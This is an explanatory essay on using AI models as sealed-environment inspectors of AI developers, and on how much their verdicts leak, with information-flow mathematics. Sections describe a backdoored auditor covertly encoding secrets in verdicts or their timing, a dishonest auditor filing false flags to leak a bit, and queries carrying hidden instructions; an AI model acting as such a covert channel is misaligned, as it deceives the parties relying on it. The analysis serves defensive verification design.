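# How AI inspectors leak secrets through verdicts and queries, and how to limit it

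## How an AI inspection works and where information can escape

In an AI inspection, an AI model reads an organisation's private records and gives an outside party a short answer on whether the organisation kept a given rule. Researchers propose such inspections for AI companies and for states that build AI, since both hold records that would settle whether they follow a rule and have strong reasons to keep those records private. The outside party never sees the records, but the answer depends on them, so whoever receives it learns something about them.

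This kind of inspection is a form of verification, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes as the problem of demonstrating to one actor that another is complying with rules both have agreed to. The group adds that an ideal scheme keeps both sides' most important secrets secure. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that the inspecting side has secrets too. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a company that sees a test in advance can train its model to pass it, which defeats the test's purpose.

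The *developer* owns the records and the secrets in them. Technical papers call this party the prover. The *auditor* is the AI model that reads the records and produces answers for the *verifier*, the party that wants assurance, which may be a regulator or a rival state. The auditor runs in a *sealed environment*, a set of isolated computers that only agreed outputs may leave.

An AI inspector falls somewhere between a human inspector and ordinary computer code. Harack contrasts humans, who can later recall whatever they saw, with code, which can be written to remember and transmit only what the job requires, and which both sides can check byte by byte. An AI model can judge messy material such as source code and internal messages, which an ordinary program cannot, and its operators can wipe it afterwards, which they cannot do to a person. But nobody can prove from its weights (the numbers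 that encode what it has learned) how it will behave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list a mutually trusted AI system as one way the United States and China might check each other's compliance. They think it could verify complex properties without revealing sensitive information, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

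### The commitments of 2026

Outside inspection of AI companies became a real prospect in the autumn of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method.

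On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members and may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

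Secrecy already limits what assessors can see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. That study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who explained the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. OpenAI limits what assessors may see in the first place. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026),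 Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

The assessors in these programmes are people who remember what they read after they leave, so a company that wants to protect a secret must either keep it from them or censor their reports. An AI auditor in a sealed environment can instead read nearly everything while releasing almost no information.

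### An invented inspection, followed through one query

The inspection described here and its numbers are invented. One developer accepts weekly inspections for a year under two rules. First, it may not train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) in a single run without giving notice. Second, it may not compute any reward from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because a model trained on such rewards may learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is really doing.

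The invented developer has three secrets:

- the size of its largest training run, which the verifier knows only to lie in one of 16 equally likely bands between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, each band reaching about 1.8 times as high as the one below;
- whether it uses a certain training method, with yes and no equally likely;
- the weights of its best model, 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each.

Before the year begins, the two sides agree which model will be the auditor, which records it will read, how each *query* (a question put to the auditor about those records) will run, and which *verdicts* (answers from a short fixed list, here "pass" and "flag") it may give. On inspection day, the developer loads its training logs, training code and filed notices into the sealed environment. The verifier needs some assurance that these records are real. Harack suggests cryptographic commitments, short fingerprints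 that the developer's hardware produces while the original computation runs, so that the developer cannot substitute other data later.

The auditor then receives the query, "Has the developer carried out any training run above 10^27 FLOP for which it filed no notice?" It searches the logs, adds up the computation used in each run, and compares the large runs with the notices. It may produce many pages of working, all of which stay inside. A separate, simple program checks that the final output is one of the two permitted words and releases it to the verifier, who receives nothing else. The operators then wipe the machines.

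The amount of information one word can give away is measured in *bits*. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart, so 4 bits single out one of 16 and, in general, log2(*n*) bits single out one of *n*. The size of the invented developer's largest run is therefore a 4-bit secret, and its use of the training method is a 1-bit secret. The developer's weights come to 1.6 x 10^13 bits.

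A yes/no answer can at best split the possibilities into two groups and show which group contains the truth. The recipient gains exactly one bit if the groups are equally likely, and less than one bit on average if they are not. One bit is a limit only on the average, so a rare answer can reveal more. Suppose one answer fits 15 of the 16 bands and the other fits only one. The common answer rules out a single band, while the rare answer reveals all 4 bits. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the average gain is about a third of a bit.

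In the hypothetical inspection, the 10^27 threshold falls exactly halfway through the 16 bands. If the developer has filed no notice and the auditor truthfully answers "pass", the verifier can rule out the upper eight bands and so learns one of the 4 bits. No engineering could prevent this, because that bit is what the rule tests. If the records do not change, the same verdict a week later reveals nothing more.

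### Trusted Capable Model Environments

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes the general design. In a Trusted Capable Model Environment, a capable AI model acts as the trusted third party that two distrustful sides usually lack. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the input and output. The paper's simplest example is an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. They enter their fortunes as 32-bit integers, the model is prompted to pick the larger, and it may output only "first" or "second".

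The environment must have three properties. *Statelessness* means that the model cannot retain anything from the data it handles. *Information flow control* means that fixed rules govern what enters and leaves, and that users can check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and able to do the task. Shumailov and colleagues sketch an extreme version in which the model is built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip, compare it with its blueprints and erase its memory. The chip sits inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and it can output only a number from 1 to 10. Each answer can still carry up to log2(10), or about 3.3, bits of information.

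One of their examples resembles the inspections that matter here. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely, for instance by leaving passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. Both approve a prompt instructing the model to output YES only if the storage would endanger customers in a breach. The model has read-only access to the code and the database, and it can output only YES or NO. Both parties are notified if the output is YES. A regulator that knows the check has run can infer NO if no notification arrives, so it learns the answer either way.

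Cryptographers have other ways to compute on private data. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. These methods come with formal proofs, most of which rest on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard. The new design rests instead on assumptions about the model and its surroundings, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that its guarantees are weaker. They think part of this weakness is unavoidable, because a rule written in ordinary language doesn't correspond exactly to any mathematical function, so nobody can prove that the model computed the right one. But the design can handle questions that cryptography cannot, such as "does this code reward the model for its chain of thought?" Cryptographic methods need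 the task written as a circuit of logic gates, and no one knows how to write that question as a circuit.

The authors also tested how well Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, could check a tightly defined problem. They asked it whether proposed colourings of a thousand random graphs gave neighbouring points different colours. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. Much stronger models now exist, so these particular figures matter little, but users of an AI auditor still get a measured error rate rather than the proof that cryptography provides.

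Both approaches reveal whatever the answer implies. Shumailov and colleagues define privacy as no party learning anything about another honest party's data. No useful answer meets that definition if taken literally, since even the answer "first" shows whose fortune is larger. The usual standard in cryptography is that nobody learns more than the answer implies. So a flawless zero-knowledge proof that the invented developer's largest run was below 10^27 FLOP would reveal the same bit as the auditor's "pass".

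The hardware is another weak spot. Designers can already build a version of the environment with confidential computing, a set of chip features that shield data during processing. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it for state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand attacks by a great power.

### Six ways out

Even if the sealed environment holds, information about the records can leave it, or outlast the inspection, by six routes:

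- Answers accumulate, so a verifier who gains a fraction of a bit from each of many different queries may end up with the whole secret.
- Where the records would support more than one answer, the auditor's choice between them can depend on something other than the rule.
- A crash, a refusal or a missing verdict is an output as well, and the contents of the records may have caused it.
- If larger records take longer to read, anyone who times the verdict can estimate their size.
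- A question can be worded so that a truthful answer exposes a secret that has nothing to do with the rule, or can carry hidden instructions to the auditor.
- Anything that persists in the auditor or its machines after the answer is open to whoever examines them next.

These routes increase an output's capacity, which is the most information it could carry whatever the auditor does. A verdict of "pass" or "flag" has a capacity of 1 bit. If the verdict can also arrive in any of 24 distinguishable hours, there are 48 possible outputs and the capacity is about 5.6 bits, enough for one message to carry both of the invented developer's smaller secrets.

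### Who is trying to learn the secret

How much of that capacity anyone can exploit depends on whose side the auditor is on and who sees its outputs.

When the verifier is curious and the auditor is honest, the verifier follows the protocol but stores every answer and draws every conclusion it can, while the auditor only answers truthfully. The verifier therefore learns whatever the true answers imply, plus anything that failures and delays reveal by accident. The developer protects itself mainly by controlling the questions. The fixed query about 10^27 FLOP reveals one bit about the invented developer's run size, but a verifier that could change the threshold each time could find the exact band in four queries.

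Matters are much worse if the auditor secretly serves the verifier, perhaps because someone trained a hidden behaviour into the model before the two sides agreed to use it. The wording of the question no longer protects anything, since the auditor can treat every distinguishable output as a symbol in a code. The developer has to assume that each output carries its full capacity. In the invented inspection, with one verdict a week under each rule, four verdicts could spell out the run size within a fortnight. False flags would start a dispute, so a careful accomplice would use differences that nobody contests, such as the hour at which a verdict arrives. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the parties have vetted the model for known backdoors beforehand. That seems reasonable between a business and its regulator, and a good deal less so between rival states. (An auditor that secretly serves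 the developer is dangerous too, but the harm is a false "pass" and not a leak.)

A third party watching the outputs might be a competitor or an intelligence service outside the agreement. Encryption hides the verdict from an eavesdropper but not when it was sent, and it does not help once the verifier publishes the verdict. An outsider may also know things that the verifier does not. Suppose a competitor knows that the invented developer filed no notice, and has worked out from the developer's chip purchases that its largest run lies in one of the two bands on either side of 10^27 FLOP. The competitor can then identify the exact band from a published "pass", while the verifier still has eight possible bands.

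## Ranking secrets by what a few leaked bits are worth

A verdict leaks very little information, so a developer deciding whether to accept an inspection needs to know which of its secrets a very small leak could damage. One leaked bit can reveal whether the developer uses a certain training method, but it is useless to a thief who wants the developer's weights, which run to trillions of bits.

An AI company's secrets can be sorted by how many bits a rival needs before it can do anything differently. For an inspection, this is more useful than sorting them by kind, which is what security specialists tend to do. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, named models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware as separate targets for Chinese companies. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on security at AI companies, names weights and algorithmic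 secrets as the two key assets.

### Facts, settings and bulk secrets

The smallest secrets are *facts* that a rival could learn in a few bits, such as whether a method works, whether a training run has finished or whether a model has reached some capability. A rival that learns from one bit that a method works can stop paying for the alternatives and persist through early failures. Ten bits could answer ten such questions, or identify the day a training run ended within a span of almost three years. A thousand bits can hold 125 characters of plain text, enough for a sentence that names a method and explains its main trick. A partial leak of a yes/no fact leaves the rival uncertain, but a strong hint may be nearly as useful as the answer.

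Small secrets of this kind can be among a company's most valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no strong link between a technique's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Some of the 20 experts in AI and security consulted for the study pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

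The same study imagines a company that keeps its research teams apart. A researcher who needs to know about another team's training recipe receives only a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an attacker who steals the summary doesn't get the recipe. But the attacker does learn that the recipe works and that the choice of data affects it, which may be the most important facts for a rival deciding how to spend its research budget.

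The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, suggests how fast rivals can follow once they know that something works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI had made the innovation first and Anthropic had since made innovations of its own, all within about six months. This is only weak evidence, since Anthropic may already have been working on the idea.

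*Settings* take tens to thousands of bits to describe. They include the dimensions of a model's architecture, the proportions of different data in its training mix, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. One leaked bit halves a setting's possible range, which helps a rival little. Ten bits fix a learning rate to within 1% across a thousandfold range. A thousand bits fix a hundred settings that precisely, which could be most of a training recipe and would let a rival skip many experiments. A partial leak helps roughly in proportion to its size, but less where settings depend on one another, as the best learning rate depends on the size of the model. Outsiders may learn some settings without any inspection, because they can partly infer a model's architecture from its outputs and response times.

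*Bulk secrets* are the weights, code and datasets. One or even ten bits of the weights are worth nothing to a rival, and a thousand bits give it only 62 of the invented developer's 10^12 parameters. Copying the whole model would take about 150 billion years at two verdicts a week and one bit per verdict.

The size of the weights therefore helps protect them, and developers can strengthen that protection by limiting how fast data leaves their machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a system in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small, trusted program that passes them to the chips running the model. The paper mentions limits on outgoing bandwidth as a possible further layer. Such a limit works well against the theft of a file with trillions of bits, but it doesn't stop a one-bit fact from leaking.

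The value of a leaked bit varies more in code and datasets than in weights. A few lines among a company's millions may contain a trick that nobody else knows, so a thousand well-chosen bits can reveal a fact or a setting. Half of a dataset is perhaps half as useful for training as the whole, but a single bit could harm a customer if it confirms that their private conversation is in the dataset.

A few small secrets also unlock large ones. A thief who has copied a file of encrypted weights needs only the key to read it, and a typical key is only 256 bits long. Learning ten bits of the key doesn't help, because 2^246 possibilities remain, but learning 226 bits leaves only about a billion, and an ordinary computer can try them all. A developer should therefore keep its encryption keys and passwords out of the records that the auditor reads.

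### What one bit is worth

Developers rarely put a public price on their secrets, but in the same CFR interview, Amodei said that AI companies hold "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". If such a secret takes five lines of 50 characters, it fills 2,000 bits and is worth $50,000 per bit. By comparison, if the invented developer's weights are worth $1 billion, 16,000 bits of them are worth a dollar. Amodei gave no calculation for his figure and was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time, so it is best treated as a rough guess from someone with an interest in the answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to put a price on the theft of particular techniques.

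An average value per bit also doesn't show how unevenly value is spread within a secret. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies an old problem in economics, in which an inventor must reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. In the paper's model, an idea is divisible, and a buyer who sees a third of its value can take that third without paying. This makes the bargaining easier to analyse, but few AI secrets work that way. Most of a training method's value may lie in the first bit, which reveals that it works, while the first billion bits of a model's weights may be worth nothing.

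A better measure starts from the decision that a rival has to make. The *value of information* is the gain in the rival's expected payoff from making that decision with the leak instead of without it. If *a* is the rival's action, *S* the secret, *Y* the leaked output and *u(a, S)* the rival's payoff, then

value of *Y* = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u(a, S)* | *Y* ] ] − max over *a* of E[ *u(a, S)* ].

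The first term is the average payoff when the rival sees the output and then picks its best action. The second is the payoff from the best action it could pick without seeing the output. The difference is never negative, because the rival can ignore what it has learned.

A hypothetical rival must decide whether to spend $100 million developing the training method from the invented inspection. The method will earn $180 million if it works, for a profit of $80 million, and nothing if it fails, for a loss of $100 million. The rival thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so its expected payoff from funding the work is a loss of $10 million. It therefore leaves the method alone, for a payoff of zero.

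Now suppose that one leaked bit tells the rival whether the developer uses the method, and that the rival takes this as proof of whether the method works. Half the time the answer is yes, so the rival funds the work and makes $80 million. Otherwise it keeps its money. Its expected payoff rises from zero to $40 million, so the bit is worth $40 million to it.

A leak's value isn't proportional to the information it carries. A leak that is right about the method only 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, but after a "yes" the rival expects to make $62 million, so the leak is still worth $31 million. It carries about half the information of a leak that is always right and has more than three-quarters of the value. A leak that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing by itself, because the rival needs to be about 56% sure before funding makes sense. Several such hints together could still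 make the rival sure enough.

The value of a leak also depends on who receives it. A rival that was already 95% sure the method worked would have funded it anyway, so perfect knowledge would be worth only $5 million to it, its expected saving from not funding a method that fails. A rival without $100 million to spend couldn't act on the leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about stolen techniques, which are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. They add that a thief without those resources could sell the technique to someone who has them.

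A rival may also have the secret already. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found that neither AI companies nor existing data centres were secure enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. An inspection can't leak a secret to a rival that has already stolen it, but the developer will seldom know whether that has happened.

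The developer's loss may be larger or smaller than the rival's gain, and none of these sums measures it. The developer could lose far more than $40 million if the two compete for the same customers, or almost nothing if they serve different markets. Only the developer can estimate its loss, and it will have to do so privately, because an honest estimate of what a fact is worth can itself leak information.

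### How quickly a secret goes stale

Most of these values shrink with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a technique's shelf life depends on how soon something better will replace it and how soon someone else will discover it independently. They think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

News that a training run has ended loses its value faster than any other fact, because the developer usually announces the resulting model. News that a developer has reached a capability also loses its value when the model is released, or sooner if a competitor gets there first. A fact about a method can stay valuable much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before it was published could have improved every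 language model it trained afterwards.

Settings fall in between. A data mixture may carry over to the next model, while a learning rate that suits one architecture and size may not suit another. A rival with a hundred settings from last year's model would still have a good starting point for its own experiments.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but it soon falls behind. Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for about $6 million in two years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a somewhat slower rate for 2012 to 2023, when the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Stolen weights therefore probably lose much of their value within a year or two, whereas a stolen method may still be useful in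 later models.

A secret's value also depends on how far apart competitors are. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A secret that would only help a Chinese company reach an American developer's current level may therefore be worth little after about seven months, while one that would help it move ahead could stay valuable for longer. Because some secrets lose their value this way, a developer can benefit from asking for a verdict to be delayed. For example, a verdict about a training run can't alert anyone that the run has finished if it arrives after the model's release.

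### Do a few bits matter?

People who work on AI inspections disagree about how seriously to take leaks of this size. One participant in an online discussion describes how an auditor that the developer doesn't trust could cheat. The auditor falsely reports a violation if the developer uses a certain training technique, and otherwise reports no violation. The false report would fail on appeal, but by then the bit would have leaked. The participant suggests that this may be acceptable, since only a few bits leak even in the worst case. The two sides could also reduce the risk by using five auditors from five countries and releasing only what a majority agree on.

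In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya is much more worried about small leaks. The paper proposes a way for rival states to check each other's use of AI chips. Programmable devices under the verifier's control would process the developer's weights, customer data and training data, so Cankaya warns that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". Cankaya is less strict about the developer's ordinary servers, where a cap on hidden bandwidth may be enough to make undeclared AI work infeasible.

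Each side uses an example that better supports the other. Weights come first in Cankaya's list, although they are the clearest case of a secret that leaking nine bits cannot hurt. The example of an acceptable leak involves a training technique, the clearest case of a secret that one bit can hurt. Customer data supports Cankaya more directly, because one bit may be enough to confirm something private about a person.

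The relaxed view seems right about weights, most settings and facts that the developer will soon announce anyway. Cankaya is right about facts that a well-funded rival is ready to act on, and about any data where one record matters by itself. The participant in the online discussion also has a different recipient in mind, a regulator that trusts the auditor, while Cankaya assumes that the verifier is a hostile state working with all of its domestic companies. A state whose companies build competing models can use the news that a training method works the same day, while a regulator with no models of its own can do little with it except pass it on.

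A verifier will also be more tempted to steal a bit that is worth more. Stephenson and colleagues calculate how valuable a secret can be before the operators of the sealed hardware protecting it have a reason to break in. For a single operator, a secret worth *V*, a penalty *C* and a chance of detection *p*, the secret is safe when the expected penalty is at least as large as the expected gain, or *pC* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*. The same condition applies to a verifier considering a covert signal. If the bit is worth $40 million and the penalty is $100 million, the penalty deters the verifier only if the chance of detection is at least 29%. A developer would struggle to reach that chance if the signal were a verdict delivered an hour late.

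### The ranking for the invented inspection

The invented inspection produces 104 verdicts a year, one a week under each of its two rules. If the auditor secretly works for the verifier, the verdicts can carry 104 bits a year, or about 580 if the verifier can also tell in which of 24 hours each verdict arrived. The table applies these totals to the developer's three secrets and to two more that such a developer would probably have: a recipe of a hundred ten-bit settings and the 256-bit key to its encrypted weights. Each row assumes that the auditor uses the whole year's leakage on that one secret.

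The table ranks secrets from most to least damaged by a small leak. The key is safe while only the words of the verdicts can carry information, but it becomes the most dangerous secret in the table once their timing can too. Replacing the key every month would limit the leak to about 48 bits per key, which is far too few to be useful.

| Secret and size | After 1 bit | After 104 bits | After 580 bits | When it goes stale |
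|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the training method, 1 bit | Fully known; worth $40 million to the invented rival | Nothing further to learn | Nothing further to learn | When someone publishes or rediscovers the method |
| Size of the largest run, 4 bits | Upper or lower half of the range, which a truthful "pass" reveals anyway if no notice was filed | Exact band | Exact band | When the developer trains a larger model or publishes the figure |
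| Training recipe, 1,000 bits | Almost nothing | About 10 of 100 settings | About 58 of 100 settings | Partly with each new generation of models |
| Key to the encrypted weights, 256 bits | Nothing | Nothing usable; 2^152 possible keys remain | The whole model, if the thief has the encrypted file | When the developer re-encrypts the weights under a new key, except for copies already stolen |
| Weights, 1.6 x 10^13 bits | Nothing | 6 parameters | 36 parameters | Over a year or two, as equally good models become cheaper |

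## Measuring how much a verdict reveals

*Quantitative information flow*, a branch of computer security, measures how much a system's output reveals about a secret that went into it. An older approach, noninterference, forbids the output from depending on the secret at all, but few useful systems can satisfy it. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives two examples of systems that can't. A password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possible password. An election has to publish a tally that depends on secret votes.

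Cryptographers use the term "acceptable leakage" for whatever an agreed output, such as an inspection verdict, gives away. They seldom study it, according to *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2019).

### Beliefs before and after a verdict

The calculation starts from a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible value of the secret before the observer sees any output. For the invented developer's largest training run, the verifier's prior is 1/16 for each of the 16 bands.

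The other input is a *channel table*, which gives the probability of each output for each value of the secret. The table below lists these probabilities for the invented query about runs above 10^27 FLOP, assuming the developer has filed no notice. It covers a perfect auditor and a hypothetical one that gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time.

| Largest run | Perfect auditor, "pass" | Perfect auditor, "flag" | Fallible auditor, "pass" | Fallible auditor, "flag" |
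|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight bands below 10^27 FLOP | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Any of the eight bands above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An observer who knows the prior and the table can work out the *posterior*, the updated probability of each secret, with Bayes' rule:

P(secret given output) = P(secret) × P(output given secret) / P(output).

Each verdict has a probability of 1/2 here. After a "pass" from the perfect auditor, each lower band has a probability of 12.5% and each upper band has a probability of 0%. After a "pass" from the fallible auditor, the probabilities are 11.25% for each lower band and 1.25% for each upper band. Every measure of leakage compares the posterior with the prior, but researchers disagree about how to express the comparison as one number.

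### Shannon leakage and its blind spot

The traditional measure uses Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty as an average number of bits. Writing *X* for the secret and *Y* for the output,

H(*X*) = sum over *x* of P(*x*) × log2(1 / P(*x*)).

*Shannon leakage* is the entropy of the secret before the output minus its average entropy afterward, or H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*). With 16 equally likely bands, the verifier starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. A verdict from the perfect auditor leaves 3 bits, so it leaks 1 bit. A verdict from the fallible auditor leaks 0.53 bits, because its errors make the verdict less informative about the secret as well as less reliable as an answer.

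Smith showed that this measure can be badly misleading when an attacker wants to guess a secret exactly. He compared two programs, and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (Ngo and Huisman, 2013) restates the comparison for a secret 64-bit number with every value equally likely. The first program outputs the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the number's last nine binary digits.

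The nine-digit program looks slightly worse by Shannon leakage, at 9 bits against 8.17 for the all-or-nothing program. But the all-or-nothing program's output reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the nine digits must still guess the other 55 and has about one chance in 36 quadrillion of getting them right. Shannon leakage doesn't reflect this difference because it is an average, so learning all 64 bits one time in eight counts the same as learning eight bits every time.

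### The chance of guessing right

Smith proposed measuring the guess directly. The *vulnerability* of a secret is the probability that an observer guesses it correctly in one try, which means choosing the most probable value. Before the output, it is

V(*X*) = max over *x* of P(*x*).

Afterwards, the observer makes the best guess for whichever output arrived, so the average chance of success is

V(*X*|*Y*) = sum over *y* of [ max over *x* of P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*) ].

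*Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of their ratio, log2( V(*X*|*Y*) / V(*X*) ). One bit of leakage means the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

Before the verdict, the invented verifier has a 1/16 chance of guessing the band of the largest run. After either verdict from the perfect auditor, eight equally likely bands remain, so the chance doubles to 1/8 and the leakage is 1 bit. With the fallible auditor, the chance rises to 11.25%, a leakage of 0.85 bits. Smith's two programs now rank in the right order, with leakages of about 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the other.

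Smith also proved that if all secrets are equally likely and the secret alone determines the output, the chance of guessing the secret correctly after seeing the output is the number of possible outputs divided by the number of possible secrets. For the perfect auditor, that is 2/16.

But the shortcut also shows a weakness: min-entropy leakage can be the same for questions that reveal different amounts. If the bands are numbered from the bottom, "Is the run in band 9?" and "Is it in band 9 or higher?" each have two possible answers, so each has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. Yet the first usually rules out only one band, while the second always rules out half of them. Their Shannon leakage differs, at 0.34 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. Smith acknowledges that the two kinds of question would behave very differently when asked in series, since *k* guesses at single values sort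 the secrets into at most *k* + 1 groups, while *k* well-chosen comparisons sort them into 2^*k*.

Ngo and Huisman conclude that no single measure is likely to suit every case. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over whether to use Shannon entropy or min-entropy. For an inspection, the choice depends on what the developer fears. Min-entropy suits a secret that is useful only when complete, such as an encryption key. Shannon entropy is a better guide to how fast a verifier can narrow down a number.

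### Leakage under any payoff

An observer may not need the exact secret, or may care more about some mistakes than others. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore let the analyst state what the observer wants. A *gain function* g(*w*, *x*) gives the payoff from making guess *w* when the secret is *x*. The best expected payoffs before and after the output are

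V_g(*X*) = max over *w* of [ sum over *x* of P(*x*) × g(*w*, *x*) ]

V_g(*X*|*Y*) = sum over *y* of { max over *w* of [ sum over *x* of P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*) × g(*w*, *x*) ] }

and *g-leakage* is log2( V_g(*X*|*Y*) / V_g(*X*) ). If the payoff is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can allow several tries, give credit for a near miss or penalise a wrong guess.

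The choice of what counts as a gain can greatly change the result. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) describes a database of 1,000 users, each with a 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one user picked at random. A thief who wants the whole database gains 10 bits out of 10,000. A thief who wants one particular user's password gains about 1 bit out of 10, since the program will probably reveal somebody else's. But a thief who wants any one password gains all 10 bits. A rival that could profit from any one of a developer's techniques is like the third thief, and a calculation based on the developer's whole archive would make the rival's gain look trivial.

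*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) uses a cancer test to show that min-entropy leakage can be zero even when an output is informative. One patient in 125 has cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy patients. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%. "No cancer" is still the best guess, so the chance of guessing right hasn't changed and the min-entropy leakage is zero. If a correct guess of "cancer" is worth 124 times as much as a correct guess of "no cancer", the same test leaks 0.87 bits. If a verifier starts with a very low probability of a violation, a flag may likewise reveal a good deal without changing the verifier's best guess.

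All these measures use a ratio, which can exaggerate small risks. Raising the chance of a correct guess from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990 counts as 10 bits, and so does raising it from 2^−10 to certainty. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the two payoffs. When the gain function is in money, this difference is the leak's value to the observer, who can compare it with the cost of an attack. The invented rival's $40 million gain from one bit about the training method is such a difference.

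### A limit that holds for any auditor

The calculations so far rely on a channel table, and a developer that doubts the auditor cannot trust any table. However, one limit on leakage depends only on the number of possible outputs.

Suppose an output can take *M* distinguishable values. An observer who has not seen it could pick one of the *M* values at random and guess the secret as if that value were the real output. The pick matches the real output with probability 1/*M*, so this strategy succeeds at least 1/*M* as often as guessing after seeing the output. Seeing the output therefore can't multiply the chance of a correct guess by more than *M*.

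The formula for vulnerability gives the same result. Each output adds max over *x* of P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*) to the observer's chance of success. P(*x*) is never larger than V(*X*), and P(*y*|*x*) is never larger than 1, so each output adds at most V(*X*). With *M* outputs,

V(*X*|*Y*) ≤ *M* × V(*X*), and so min-entropy leakage ≤ log2(*M*).

If the auditor gives *k* answers, each from a list of *m* values, the whole series can be treated as one output with *m*^*k* possible values. It therefore leaks at most log2(*m*^*k*) = *k* log2(*m*) bits.

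The proof does not depend on how the auditor chooses its answers. The auditor may lie, answer at random, follow a code shared with the verifier, or make each answer depend on all the earlier ones. The limit also covers a verifier that chooses each query based on earlier answers, because under any plan the verifier follows, the series of answers still has only *m*^*k* possible values.

The list must include every outcome the observer can tell apart. If the auditor can also stay silent, *m* is 3 and the yearly limit for the invented inspection rises from 104 bits to about 165.

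Knowing something about the auditor can tighten the limit. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, proved that the ratio for a given channel table is largest when all secrets are equally likely, and that it then equals the sum of the highest number in each output's column. For the invented fallible auditor, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, or 0.85 bits. For a perfect auditor it is 2, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for any auditor with two possible outputs.

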